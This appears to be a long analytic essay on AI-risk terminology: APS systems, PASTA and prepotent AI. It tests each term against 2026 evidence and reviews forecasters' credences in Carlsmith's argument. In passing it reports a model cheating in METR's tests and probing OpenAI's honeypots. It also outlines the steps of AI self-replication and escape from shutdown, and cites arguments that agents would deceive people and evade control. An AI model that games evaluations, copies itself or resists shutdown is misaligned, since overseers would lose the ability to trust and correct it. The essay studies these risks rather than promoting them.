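Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Carlsmith and Karnofsky used, now works at METR. Mowshowitz reports that she thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. PASTA could still be some way off, because research can speed up dramatically while people still do essential parts of it. METR found that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR's conclusion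 this way: AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

Judgement seems to be one thing people still have to provide. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's newest tests of public models. In one test, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best when a computer can check the answer, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice.

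PASTA therefore doesn't exist yet, even for AI research alone. Automating science as a whole is further off, because science also includes laboratory work that none of these tests measure. Whether a system qualifies will be harder to judge when few exceptions remain. If people still choose the questions but AI does everything else, someone would have to decide whether that counts as "essentially all" of the work.

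### Prepotence: a test nobody can run

Existing AI clearly doesn't meet the impact clause in the definition of prepotent AI. It has changed the way many people work, but it hasn't transformed the Earth as much as humanity has. People could observe a change on that scale, although perhaps only after it was well under way.

Under the other clause, a system is prepotent only if humanity couldn't stop the transformation even if everyone agreed to. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can get everyone to agree. A realistic trial would also mean releasing the system and seeing whether people could stop it. If they did, the system wasn't prepotent at the time, but if it was prepotent, the trial would have caused the transformation it was meant to prevent.

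A failed attempt to shut down an AI system rarely shows that the system is prepotent, because a few people or one government might be unable to shut down a system that all governments could shut down together. A successful shutdown can show that a system isn't prepotent.

There are no earlier cases of prepotent AI to learn from. Engineers, by contrast, can predict when a bridge will collapse without destroying it, because they have already broken many similar beams. A test result could also go out of date, since a system can become prepotent without changing, for example once hospitals and power stations depend on it.

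Some indirect evidence suggests that people can still stop existing systems. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. This shows that one company could interrupt its own work, but it is weaker evidence that people could stop a model that many companies already rely on, or one whose files anyone can download.

Tests of self-replication could also provide partial evidence. To spread without human help, an AI system would have to get access to computers, copy its files to them, run the copies and keep people from removing them. Testers can check some of these steps safely on an isolated network. AISI's simulated attacks already show that models can take over weakly defended machines, which is relevant to the first step.

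A model that passed every step would be harder to get rid of, because switching off one data centre might leave copies elsewhere. But the ability to copy itself wouldn't be enough to make it prepotent. A model that failed could still become prepotent in another way, since an economy can come to depend on machines that never copy themselves.

The table applies each clause to the systems of late November 2026.

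| Clause | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| APS: advanced capability | Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with elite debaters; AISI's simulated attacks; OpenAI's tests of Astra (self-reported) | Met for persuasion by text; partly met for hacking |
| APS: agentic planning | METR's time horizons; AISI's 32-step attack | Met |
| APS: strategic awareness | GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests and its attempts on OpenAI's honeypots (the latter self-reported) | Partly met |
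| PASTA: essentially all the human work in science and technology | METR's assessment of Anthropic; OpenAI's success rates on research tasks (self-reported) | Not met |
| Prepotent AI: impact at least as great as humanity's | No AI has yet changed the Earth on that scale | Not met |
| Prepotent AI: humanity couldn't stop it | OpenAI's training pauses (self-reported); tests of individual steps in self-replication | Cannot be tested in advance |

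## Whether the new terms made disagreement easier to locate

A definition that is hard to test can still help people find out what they disagree about, which was one of Carlsmith's aims. He said his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market, but he gave probabilities to communicate his best guesses and make disagreement more productive. He warned in a footnote that people who disagreed about a premise might be interpreting it differently.

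Open Philanthropy then had other people read the report and assign their own probabilities to the six premises. The public results from 12 reviewers and 21 superforecasters are the best evidence about whether any of the new terms improved the debate. There is less to compare for the other two terms because Karnofsky gave dates for PASTA without dividing his argument into numbered premises, and Critch and Krueger didn't estimate how likely prepotent AI is.

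### Where the reviewers parted

The reviewers included philosophers such as Thorstad and Tarsney, AI safety researchers such as Soares, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. The table lists ten reviewers' conditional credences next to Carlsmith's.

| Reviewer | 1. APS systems feasible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity disempowered | 6. Existential catastrophe | Overall |
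|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
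| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

Soares chose the numbers in his row quickly, and they multiply to 69%. His higher figure comes from the three-premise version of the argument, and he thought even that one was too low.

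The totals alone would hide some large disagreements. Wallace and the engineer both arrived at about 2%, but Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070, while the engineer was 90% confident that someone could build them. If APS systems become feasible, Wallace's estimates give about a 17% chance of catastrophe, roughly twice Carlsmith's. The engineer's give only about 2.5%, mostly because the engineer expected warnings from early failures to prevent bigger ones.

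Thorstad's disagreement with Carlsmith is even easier to locate. He thought APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five million. He doubted that people would have strong reasons to build such systems, that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that humanity would permanently lose power.

Disagreement about premise 1, that APS systems will become feasible, accounts for only a modest part of the spread. The product of Soares's six numbers is about 170 times Garfinkel's. Their different credences in premise 1 contribute a factor of 2.8, those in premise 3 a factor of 6, those in premise 5 a factor of 3.2, and those in the other three premises together another 3.2. On a logarithmic scale, premise 1 makes up about a fifth of the gap. It also explains about a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of the totals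 among the nine reviewers who gave all six numbers, leaving out Thorstad because his are so extreme. Premises 3 and 5 explain about a quarter each. If those nine had all been certain of premise 1, their totals would still have ranged from just over 1% to 81%.

Lifland is the simplest example. He gave premise 1 the same 65% as Carlsmith but reached a total six times as high, so their disagreement lies in the other premises. Small differences can be located the same way. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that his estimate was 4% rather than Carlsmith's 5% mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, though he considered the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty.

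Soares and Carlsmith also knew which premise they disagreed about, so they could argue over something specific. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Soares argues that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. He thinks abilities can improve suddenly once a system's thinking is good enough, so AI might go from the first level of ability to the second too quickly to give a warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering a higher probability for premise 5 for this reason.

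Soares and Carlsmith disagreed more about how people would respond to a warning. Soares pointed to the coronavirus, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and had provoked a strong reaction. He imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, and expected this to lead to research bans and international coordination. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he didn't expect an AI to be capable of that much damage without being capable of more.

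### What the superforecasters made of it

Most of the reviewers knew the debate about AI risk. To get a different kind of reader, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed the report and made their forecasts separately. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. All of them could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023. The table gives the median forecast for each question.

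| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
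| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' lower figure in the bottom row comes from the last three premises. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three, which include whether AI will become very capable and how hard it will be to make safe. Multiplying their final medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, compared with his 21%. They were more optimistic about what would happen afterwards. For the last three premises together, their medians multiply to 0.5%, and his credences to about 25%.

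This discovery is useful because it changes which arguments might persuade them. More evidence of rapid AI progress would do little, since they already expected it. They would need reasons to think that companies and governments couldn't prevent or contain a disaster.

Carlsmith updated only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. The written reviews hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on events decades away, where their record is less proven. He also thought premise 6 was largely an ethical question, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to replace humanity in power depends partly on what kind of future you value. Skill at predicting events helps less with that.

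The superforecasters disagreed widely with one another, which the medians don't show. In the first round, their credences in premise 1 ranged from 5% to 91.5%, and in premise 4 from 0.001% to 100%. Even with a shared definition, they were far apart on whether the systems it described would exist. It's also hard to say why the medians changed between rounds, because the superforecasters had discussed the questions, the group had grown, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

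### APS systems and AGI in the same exercise

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI, the older term. Their final median forecasts were a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They therefore thought APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he wasn't sure the difference justified such a large gap.

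The direction makes sense because an APS system doesn't need broadly human abilities. Assuming any AGI would also be an APS system, the medians imply a roughly even chance that APS systems feasible by 2070 would arrive without AGI.

Another question asked whether, if AGI existed by 2070, losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. The median answer was 6%. The comparable figure for APS systems is only about 1.3%, found by dividing the 1% total for Carlsmith's argument by the 80% for premise 1. We would also expect a lower figure for a stricter category.

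But the AGI question allowed another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen, and it covered any loss of control, including cases where one of Carlsmith's premises fails. Either difference could explain much of the gap. The comparison shows that the superforecasters didn't treat "APS system" as a synonym for AGI, but it can't show which term led to better forecasts. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign forecasters one of the two terms and ask both groups about the same outcome by the same date.

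A separate forecasting tournament, which asked simply about AI rather than "APS systems", found that superforecasters worry less than specialists. The median specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up that looked for the causes of this disagreement in another way, by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it.

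### When one definition gets two answers

The surveys of AI researchers are a reason not to read too much into the gap between 80% and 40%, because the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour have stayed decades apart in every round. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability. The 2016 dates come from the intervals in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

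| Year of survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which calls the gap surprising and gives no definite cause for it. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart, so the two wordings mainly changed how long people thought AI might take if it didn't arrive soon.

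The definitions may not explain the difference between the forecasts, because the questions around them also differed. Only people forecasting HLMI had to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Those forecasting full automation first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work in detail could lead people to expect automation to take longer. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

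Even with the same definition, answers can differ greatly depending on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist after fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second.

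Everyone who reviewed Carlsmith's report read the same premises, so we can't tell how much their estimates depended on the wording. A longer, more careful definition doesn't necessarily reduce this problem, because it removes some ambiguities but also gives people more conditions to interpret.

### Does multiplying premises make the total too low?

Soares had a more basic worry, that people trying to seem reasonably uncertain will tend to give each premise a probability of around 50%. Six premises then produce a combined probability of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three produce 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it was mostly a product of this method, which people call the multi-stage fallacy.

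The problem gets worse if one underlying fact affects every premise. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society is competent at handling AI. If it is, each of six premises has a 10% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 90% chance. Considered separately, every premise has a probability of 50%, which suggests a total of 1.6%. The correct total is almost 27%:

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 0.27

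Someone who took the earlier premises into account would start at 50%, then give the second premise 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%, because each premise that turned out true would be further evidence of incompetence. Soares thinks people rarely raise their numbers this much. His example is a forecast by Nate Silver that divided Donald Trump's path to the presidential nomination into stages. If Trump got through the first few, he was probably a better campaigner than Silver had assumed, so the later stages should have looked much easier.

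Carlsmith accepted that this can happen but replied that some arguments do need several things to be true. It would be reasonable, for example, to multiply the probabilities that someone will win the lottery, be struck by lightning and be eaten by a shark. If a hidden factor connects the premises, he would rather make that factor a premise and estimate its probability. He also doubted that his own premises were so closely connected, since how hard it is to align AI seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond.

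Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument had produced the same 5%, but Soares pointed out that three premises still push the total down, only less. Carlsmith had also tried stating the argument positively, as reasons why people would be fine, but this didn't address Soares's objection, because catastrophe still required every premise to go wrong. With six premises at 50% each, survival would look 98% likely.

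Soares suggested also listing things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of having all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without one of them. If they had an even chance of surviving whenever something on the list was missing, and were sure to survive when all three were present, their overall chance would rise to about 61%.

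The evidence from the forecasts is mixed. Most superforecasters' overall estimates were the product of their six answers. But one gave a total of 15% when the answers multiplied to 0.4%, and another gave 5% when the product was less than 0.01%. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his total was 65%. These three forecasters may have found the product too low once they saw it, or they may have been thinking of catastrophes that the premises leave out. Another superforecaster gave a total of 12%, which was lower than the product of 16%. The bias Soares describes is probably real for some people, but it can't explain most of the spread, since everyone used roughly the same method and their totals still differed widely.

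Lifland also thought the argument encouraged people to imagine the wrong goal, because it has them ask how one system, or a few, might cause a catastrophe rather than how the world could reach a position where nobody was likely to cause one. The difference matters most when many groups can build dangerous AI. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten would avoid it would be only about 35%, which a reader picturing a single careful company could easily miss.

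Carlsmith agreed that people would need to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would be too broad a task, because people might also misuse safe AI or suffer a catastrophe unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that it would still help to know which states were stable enough to prevent the obvious AI catastrophes. Lifland's point seems right and is a reason to add premises about safety, but it doesn't make the existing ones useless.

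### The definition and the premises

Most of what these exercises revealed came from dividing the argument into premises, and would probably have emerged whatever the machines were called. People can disagree about whether governments would respond to a trillion-dollar disaster without agreeing on what counts as agentic planning. Premise 2 depends much more on the definition, because people who expect capable AI without planning or strategic awareness can express that view there. But only four of the 33 reviewers and superforecasters gave it less than 50%, and it explains 4% of the spread among the nine reviewers.

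Other reviewers besides Garfinkel also had doubts about the definition. Lifland wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and Thorstad had questions about it and about planning. One superforecaster answered every question twice, under two different readings of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two forecasts for the published table.

Soares replaced the definition with his own idea of AI worth worrying about, which was roughly AI that could think deeply enough to invent things like deadly nanomachines. He and Carlsmith could still locate many of their disagreements, which suggests that the premises can help people do this without a shared term. However, Soares recognised that he might have scarier systems in mind than Carlsmith did, which could explain some of the difference in their numbers. If two people give premise 5 probabilities of 95% and 40% but are imagining different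 machines, they may not disagree about anything, and a shared definition makes this kind of confusion less likely.

The definition was also useful for discussing AI that lacks the three properties. In one of Lifland's hopeful scenarios, companies slow down while safe, non-APS AI monitors for dangerous APS systems. He could describe this in a sentence because the term distinguishes the two kinds of AI.

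It also led Soares and Carlsmith to discuss whether an AI could design a working nanomachine without planning, which the premises don't address. Soares thought that any AI able to do this must already be planning, because it has to concentrate on the few facts that matter for making the machine work. Carlsmith wondered whether an AI might do it more mechanically, the way a squirrel hides nuts for the winter without working out what else would help it survive. Such an AI could be very useful and have no tendency to seek power. Soares agreed that if this were possible, it would be the best way anyone knew of to save the world, but he didn't expect it to work.

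## Whether the vocabulary spread or splintered

Writers who took up Carlsmith's argument often dropped his acronym and described the three properties of APS systems in other words, sometimes with slightly different meanings. "PASTA" and "prepotent AI" drew mixed reactions from the start, but the ideas behind them have since appeared in company policies, laws and other people's definitions.

### Forecasters, summarisers and career advisers

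Some forecasters adopted the acronym "APS". One was Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report and co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2022 he asked the group for the probability of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", which means assuming that no catastrophe happens before APS systems exist. *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* gives a combined answer of 25% from 11 people, whose individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

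The same survey asked about "transformative AI" and "AGI". The FTX Foundation, which had requested the AGI questions, defined AGI roughly as AI that changes the world as profoundly as if cheap AI could replace all human labour. This defined AGI by its effect, much as Karnofsky had defined transformative AI. The forecasters gave transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100 and AGI 73%. But only the question about transformative AI assumed that no catastrophe came earlier, and a 10% chance of such a catastrophe would be enough to explain the gap.

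Most of these forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. But another reader searched the page for the meaning of "APS", couldn't find it, and learned it only when someone explained. Lifland had linked the term to Carlsmith's definition, but the reader hadn't read the linked page closely enough to find the list of properties.

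*AI probability trees*, an online summary of Carlsmith's argument with an interactive chart, avoids this problem by calling APS systems "Carlsmith's version of AGI". That is easier to follow, but it brings back the term Carlsmith was trying to avoid. The summary also shortens his standard to outperforming the best humans at advanced tasks, being able to plan, and having accurate models of the world. This version leaves out power, though the full definition appears further down the page. An AI that forecast the weather better than anyone and planned where to send weather balloons would meet the short version, even if it knew nothing about computers, money or people.

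People can also lose the distinctions by assuming a more capable system. If a system is superhuman at every important task, including political strategy, it presumably understands power, so strategic awareness need not be considered separately. Carlsmith's first premise is then about whether advanced AI will be an agent. This is reasonable for a superintelligence, but it leaves out the weaker systems that he set a low capability threshold to include.

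80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, has described the same cluster of properties twice. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* describes the first version, from 2022, which was about AI systems that make sophisticated plans, understand the world well enough to evaluate obstacles and opportunities strategically, and might be extremely capable at tasks like hacking and persuasion. This is close to Carlsmith's definition.

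In 2025 a new article replaced it. Zershaaneh, announcing the change for 80,000 Hours, explained that the old profile had made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one used recent evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* credits Carlsmith's report as a major source, but each of the three characteristics it lists differs from his:

| Carlsmith's APS systems | The 2025 profile |
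|---|---|
| Plan in pursuit of objectives, which may be short-term | Have long-term goals and can carry out complex plans |
| Understand what gaining and keeping power would bring about | Understand themselves and the world well, and can get round obstacles |
| Outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power | Have highly advanced capabilities compared with existing AI and with humans |

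The first change makes the category narrower, because it excludes a system that plans only its next answer. That probably brings it closer to the systems people should worry about. The second makes it broader in one way, because a robot could understand itself and its surroundings very well without having thought about power. 80,000 Hours wrote that existing systems lacked all three characteristics. This doesn't mean that no APS system existed, because an AI that plans over a few hours could meet Carlsmith's condition but not theirs.

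*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* also replaces the term. It divides the argument into simpler claims, for example that some "capable AI systems" will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. "Capable" is much vaguer than Carlsmith's definition, but an appendix prints his premises next to these claims, so readers can check what changed.

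### Reactions to "PASTA" and "prepotent"

Karnofsky introduced the acronym PASTA in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, with a footnote that began "I'm sorry." He thought the name would make the rest of his series slightly more fun to read. One early commenter thought it "sounds kinda silly" and suggested "R&D Automation" instead. The commenter didn't mind the name but expected it to make the idea harder to pitch to newcomers.

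"R&D Automation" is easier to understand than "PASTA", but it also covers partial automation, such as a company automating a third of its research. Karnofsky's argument depends on AI that can do essentially all of the work. "PASTA" is a silly name, but readers were unlikely to assume they already knew what it meant.

Plainer names have nevertheless become common. METR called its 2026 study of Anthropic an assessment of "AI R&D Acceleration", and OpenAI's goal is an "automated AI researcher". *AutoResearch AI* (2026) covers much of the same ground as Karnofsky under the name "AutoResearch", which it divides into layers. In the first layer, software helps people search, combine and organise scientific knowledge. In the next, AI systems carry out limited operations themselves, so far only in controlled fields. Neither layer gives AI "scientific closure", which seems to mean the final judgement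 about what a piece of research has established.

Unlike the term PASTA, the layers are useful for describing existing systems. PASTA doesn't distinguish a system that falls slightly short of it from one that only finds papers. But the layers can make the last step look like just another step. On Karnofsky's account, it matters far more than the others because people remain the bottleneck until that step is reached.

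"Prepotent" was received more favourably. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, described it as potentially more useful than "superintelligence" for analysing existential risk. The blogger had heard Critch complain that people who worried about human extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism. Some of them had started saying that keeping self-driving cars from crashing wasn't really AI safety, which confused everyone else.

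Critch's vocabulary also led the blogger to question the assumption that solving the alignment problem would prevent an AI catastrophe. The blogger doubted they could have questioned it before learning to separate "existential safety" from safety in general. This is one of the few direct reports of a new term helping someone notice a hidden assumption. However, the terms that helped most were "existential safety" and "delegation", which Critch and Krueger use in place of "alignment". "Alignment" makes most sense for one machine and one person, while people can delegate tasks to many machines at once, so "delegation" makes it easier to ask what happens when those machines interact.

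The post also raised the question of whether a superintelligence that isn't prepotent is a meaningful concept. Critch and Krueger's definition allows for one, such as a superintelligence that people keep under control, but if an enthusiastic reader could doubt this, others probably would too.

Critch has since relied more on other terms, and his examples may have outlasted "prepotent". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes one of them, the production web, as a scenario alongside *AI 2027*, a widely read story about the near future of AI. The production web describes companies that no longer need people, and readers can understand it without knowing the term "prepotent".

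### When the same word changes its meaning

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had tried to subdivide "transformative AI" before any of the three newer terms existed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* compares four definitions from earlier writers. Two refer to a change like the industrial revolution, and one to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". The fourth covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which would include a huge range of systems. Meanwhile, consultants, think tanks and the White House were using "transforming" to describe the effects AI was already having on banking and American life.

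Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed three levels, each with a historical comparison:

- Narrowly transformative AI could permanently change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI could permanently change most important parts of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI could also cause changes as extreme as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

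The levels all involve "practically irreversible" change, which is change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse. This resembles the unstoppable clause in the definition of prepotent AI, but it is much easier to satisfy. Critch and Krueger ask whether people could stop a transformation if they all agreed to, whereas Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count a change as irreversible even if the main obstacle is that nobody wants to give up the benefits. They point out that abolishing electricity would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. By their standard, irreversible change is fairly common and often welcome.

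The levels usefully separate claims of very different sizes, but they leave "transformative AI" with two meanings, because Karnofsky uses the term for what they call "radically transformative AI". Someone who reads that transformative AI is likely within ten years has to find out whether the writer expects a change comparable to electricity or to the industrial revolution. One commenter on Karnofsky's forecasts recommended switching to "radically transformative AI" because the shorter term was already losing its force.

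Abbreviations can cause the same trouble. When Karnofsky called the respondents to the HLMI survey inconsistent, a reader objected that machines with human-level intelligence wouldn't necessarily be able to do everyone's job. The reader was relying on Karnofsky's expansion of HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", but the survey's term was "high-level machine intelligence", which required machines to do every task better than people. The reader's objection disappeared after finding the survey's definition, and Karnofsky corrected the name on his site.

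The term "strategic awareness" has also shifted in use. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) group it with agency and long-range planning as "Property X". They compare AI to electricity generation, which endangers the climate only when it is both large-scale and high-carbon. Likewise, they think AI becomes dangerous when it combines great capability with a lot of Property X. Regulators could therefore limit either one, but Matteucci and colleagues prefer to limit Property X because they think most of the benefits people want from AI, including drug discovery and fusion power, don't need much of it.

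Matteucci and colleagues describe strategic awareness as understanding the world "through a lens of power", which is close to Carlsmith's meaning, but they apply the term much more loosely when rating real systems. They rate Gato, a multi-task DeepMind model, highly, partly because it has strategic awareness "within each domain of application". Under Carlsmith's definition, awareness limited to a single game doesn't count, which is why AlphaGo didn't qualify. Matteucci and colleagues also think Tesla's self-driving software might have limited strategic awareness because it predicts what other road users intend to do, and that facial recognition might have some because it models human emotions. One of Carlsmith's test questions for strategic awareness is what would happen if the system had more computing power, and a car can predict what other drivers will do without being able to answer that.

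A regulator using Carlsmith's meaning would ignore the car, while one following these ratings might want to examine it. Matteucci and colleagues acknowledge that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it directly yet. They still expect experts to agree closely on how much of it a system has, and they argue that a vague cluster is enough to begin making policy. They may be right about experts' overall ratings, but the only published ratings are their own. Their reasons for those ratings also show that people can agree on a system's rating while meaning different things by the parts of that rating.

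"Alignment" has splintered the most. 80,000 Hours lists six definitions from the literature, three of which define "intent aligned" in different ways. For the researcher Paul Christiano, it means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, defines it as a condition on the best possible behaviour for the AI's objective, and Critch allows an institution to take the place of the operator. 80,000 Hours, which explains the problem to the public, mostly avoids the word "aligned" because of these disagreements.

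### Similar features under newer names

Other researchers have named systems by features much like Carlsmith's without adopting his term. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues write about "long-term planning agents". They argue that a sufficiently capable one would have reason to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing probably wouldn't reveal this. They therefore want to prohibit developers from building such agents. Their emphasis on long time horizons suits a ban better than Carlsmith's definition would, because a law against every APS system could also prohibit a very skilled one that only ever planned its next answer.

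The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the "automated coder", an AI system that could replace all the people who write code for an AI project. Automating that work is a small part of PASTA. A company might have an automated coder while people still chose every experiment, so forecasters can estimate when the automated coder will arrive without deciding whether the rest of PASTA will follow.

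Karnofsky himself turned to still narrower terms. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposed specifying in advance which AI abilities would require developers to add particular safeguards, such as the ability to help someone without expertise make a chemical or biological weapon. Tripwires naturally differ from PASTA, which was meant to show why a whole century might be important, because they are meant to show when a company has to act.

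Some writers prefer a list of abilities to a single category. The first *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, lists capabilities that could help AI undermine human control, including situational awareness, persuasion, and the ability to act as an agent, copy itself and develop other AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats situational awareness, power-seeking, autonomous replication and agency as separate dangerous capabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as conditions for an existential risk from autonomous AI.

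"Access" is a useful addition. Carlsmith's definition describes what a system can do and what it understands, but the same model is more dangerous with a bank account and an internet connection than without them. Persistence, the ability to keep going when people try to stop it, covers part of what Critch and Krueger meant by "unstoppable". Calling power-seeking a capability is less helpful, because a system might be able to seek power and never do so, and Carlsmith built his argument to treat the ability and the behavior separately.

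The table compares what each term requires, with a dash where the definition has no such requirement.

| Term | Used by | Breadth | Agency | Particular tasks | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS system | Carlsmith | – | Planning that takes account of power | At least some that bring power | – |
| PASTA | Karnofsky | All of science and technology | – | The human work needed to speed up research | – |
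| Prepotent AI | Critch and Krueger | – | – | – | A transformation that humanity can't stop |
| Transformative AI, at three levels | *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* | – | – | – | Potential for practically irreversible change |
| Property X | Matteucci and colleagues | – | Planning, awareness and similar traits | – | – |
| Long-term planning agent | Cohen and colleagues | – | Planning over a long period | – | – |
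| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | – | – | All the coding for an AI project | – |
| Tripwire capability | Karnofsky | – | – | One dangerous task, such as helping to make a weapon | – |
| Control-undermining capabilities | *International AI Safety Report* | – | One item on the list | Several others, such as persuasion | – |

Hardly any of these terms require broad ability, so the people who coined them largely moved away from general intelligence, as Carlsmith, Karnofsky and Critch had. Some defined their terms by agency instead, others by a task or an effect, so evidence about one term often has little bearing on the others. For example, an AI could be an automated coder without being a long-term planning agent, or the reverse.

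### Company thresholds and Washington's "super intelligence"

AI companies have mostly defined dangerous AI by the tasks it can perform. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking and Anthropic's threshold for dramatically faster AI research each concern one kind of work. This is practical because different dangers need different safeguards. If a model becomes dangerously good at hacking, the company can limit who may use that ability, but this won't help much if the model has learned to conceal its behaviour from the company's own staff. Classifying a model as an "APS system" would give a company reason to worry but wouldn't identify which safeguard to add.

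Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to Carlsmith's other two properties. Its February 2025 version defines levels of "instrumental reasoning" by whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, DeepMind couldn't rule out the model undermining human control. This is narrower than strategic awareness in one respect, because it also requires stealth, which a model could lack even if it understood power perfectly.

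Separate thresholds could miss a dangerous combination of abilities. A model might fall just below the limits for hacking, persuasion and instrumental reasoning and still be able to do serious harm by using all three together. Carlsmith's definition draws attention to such cases because it describes a system that has several properties at once. But a company would also need to test the abilities together, and thresholds are harder to write for abilities that matter only in combination.

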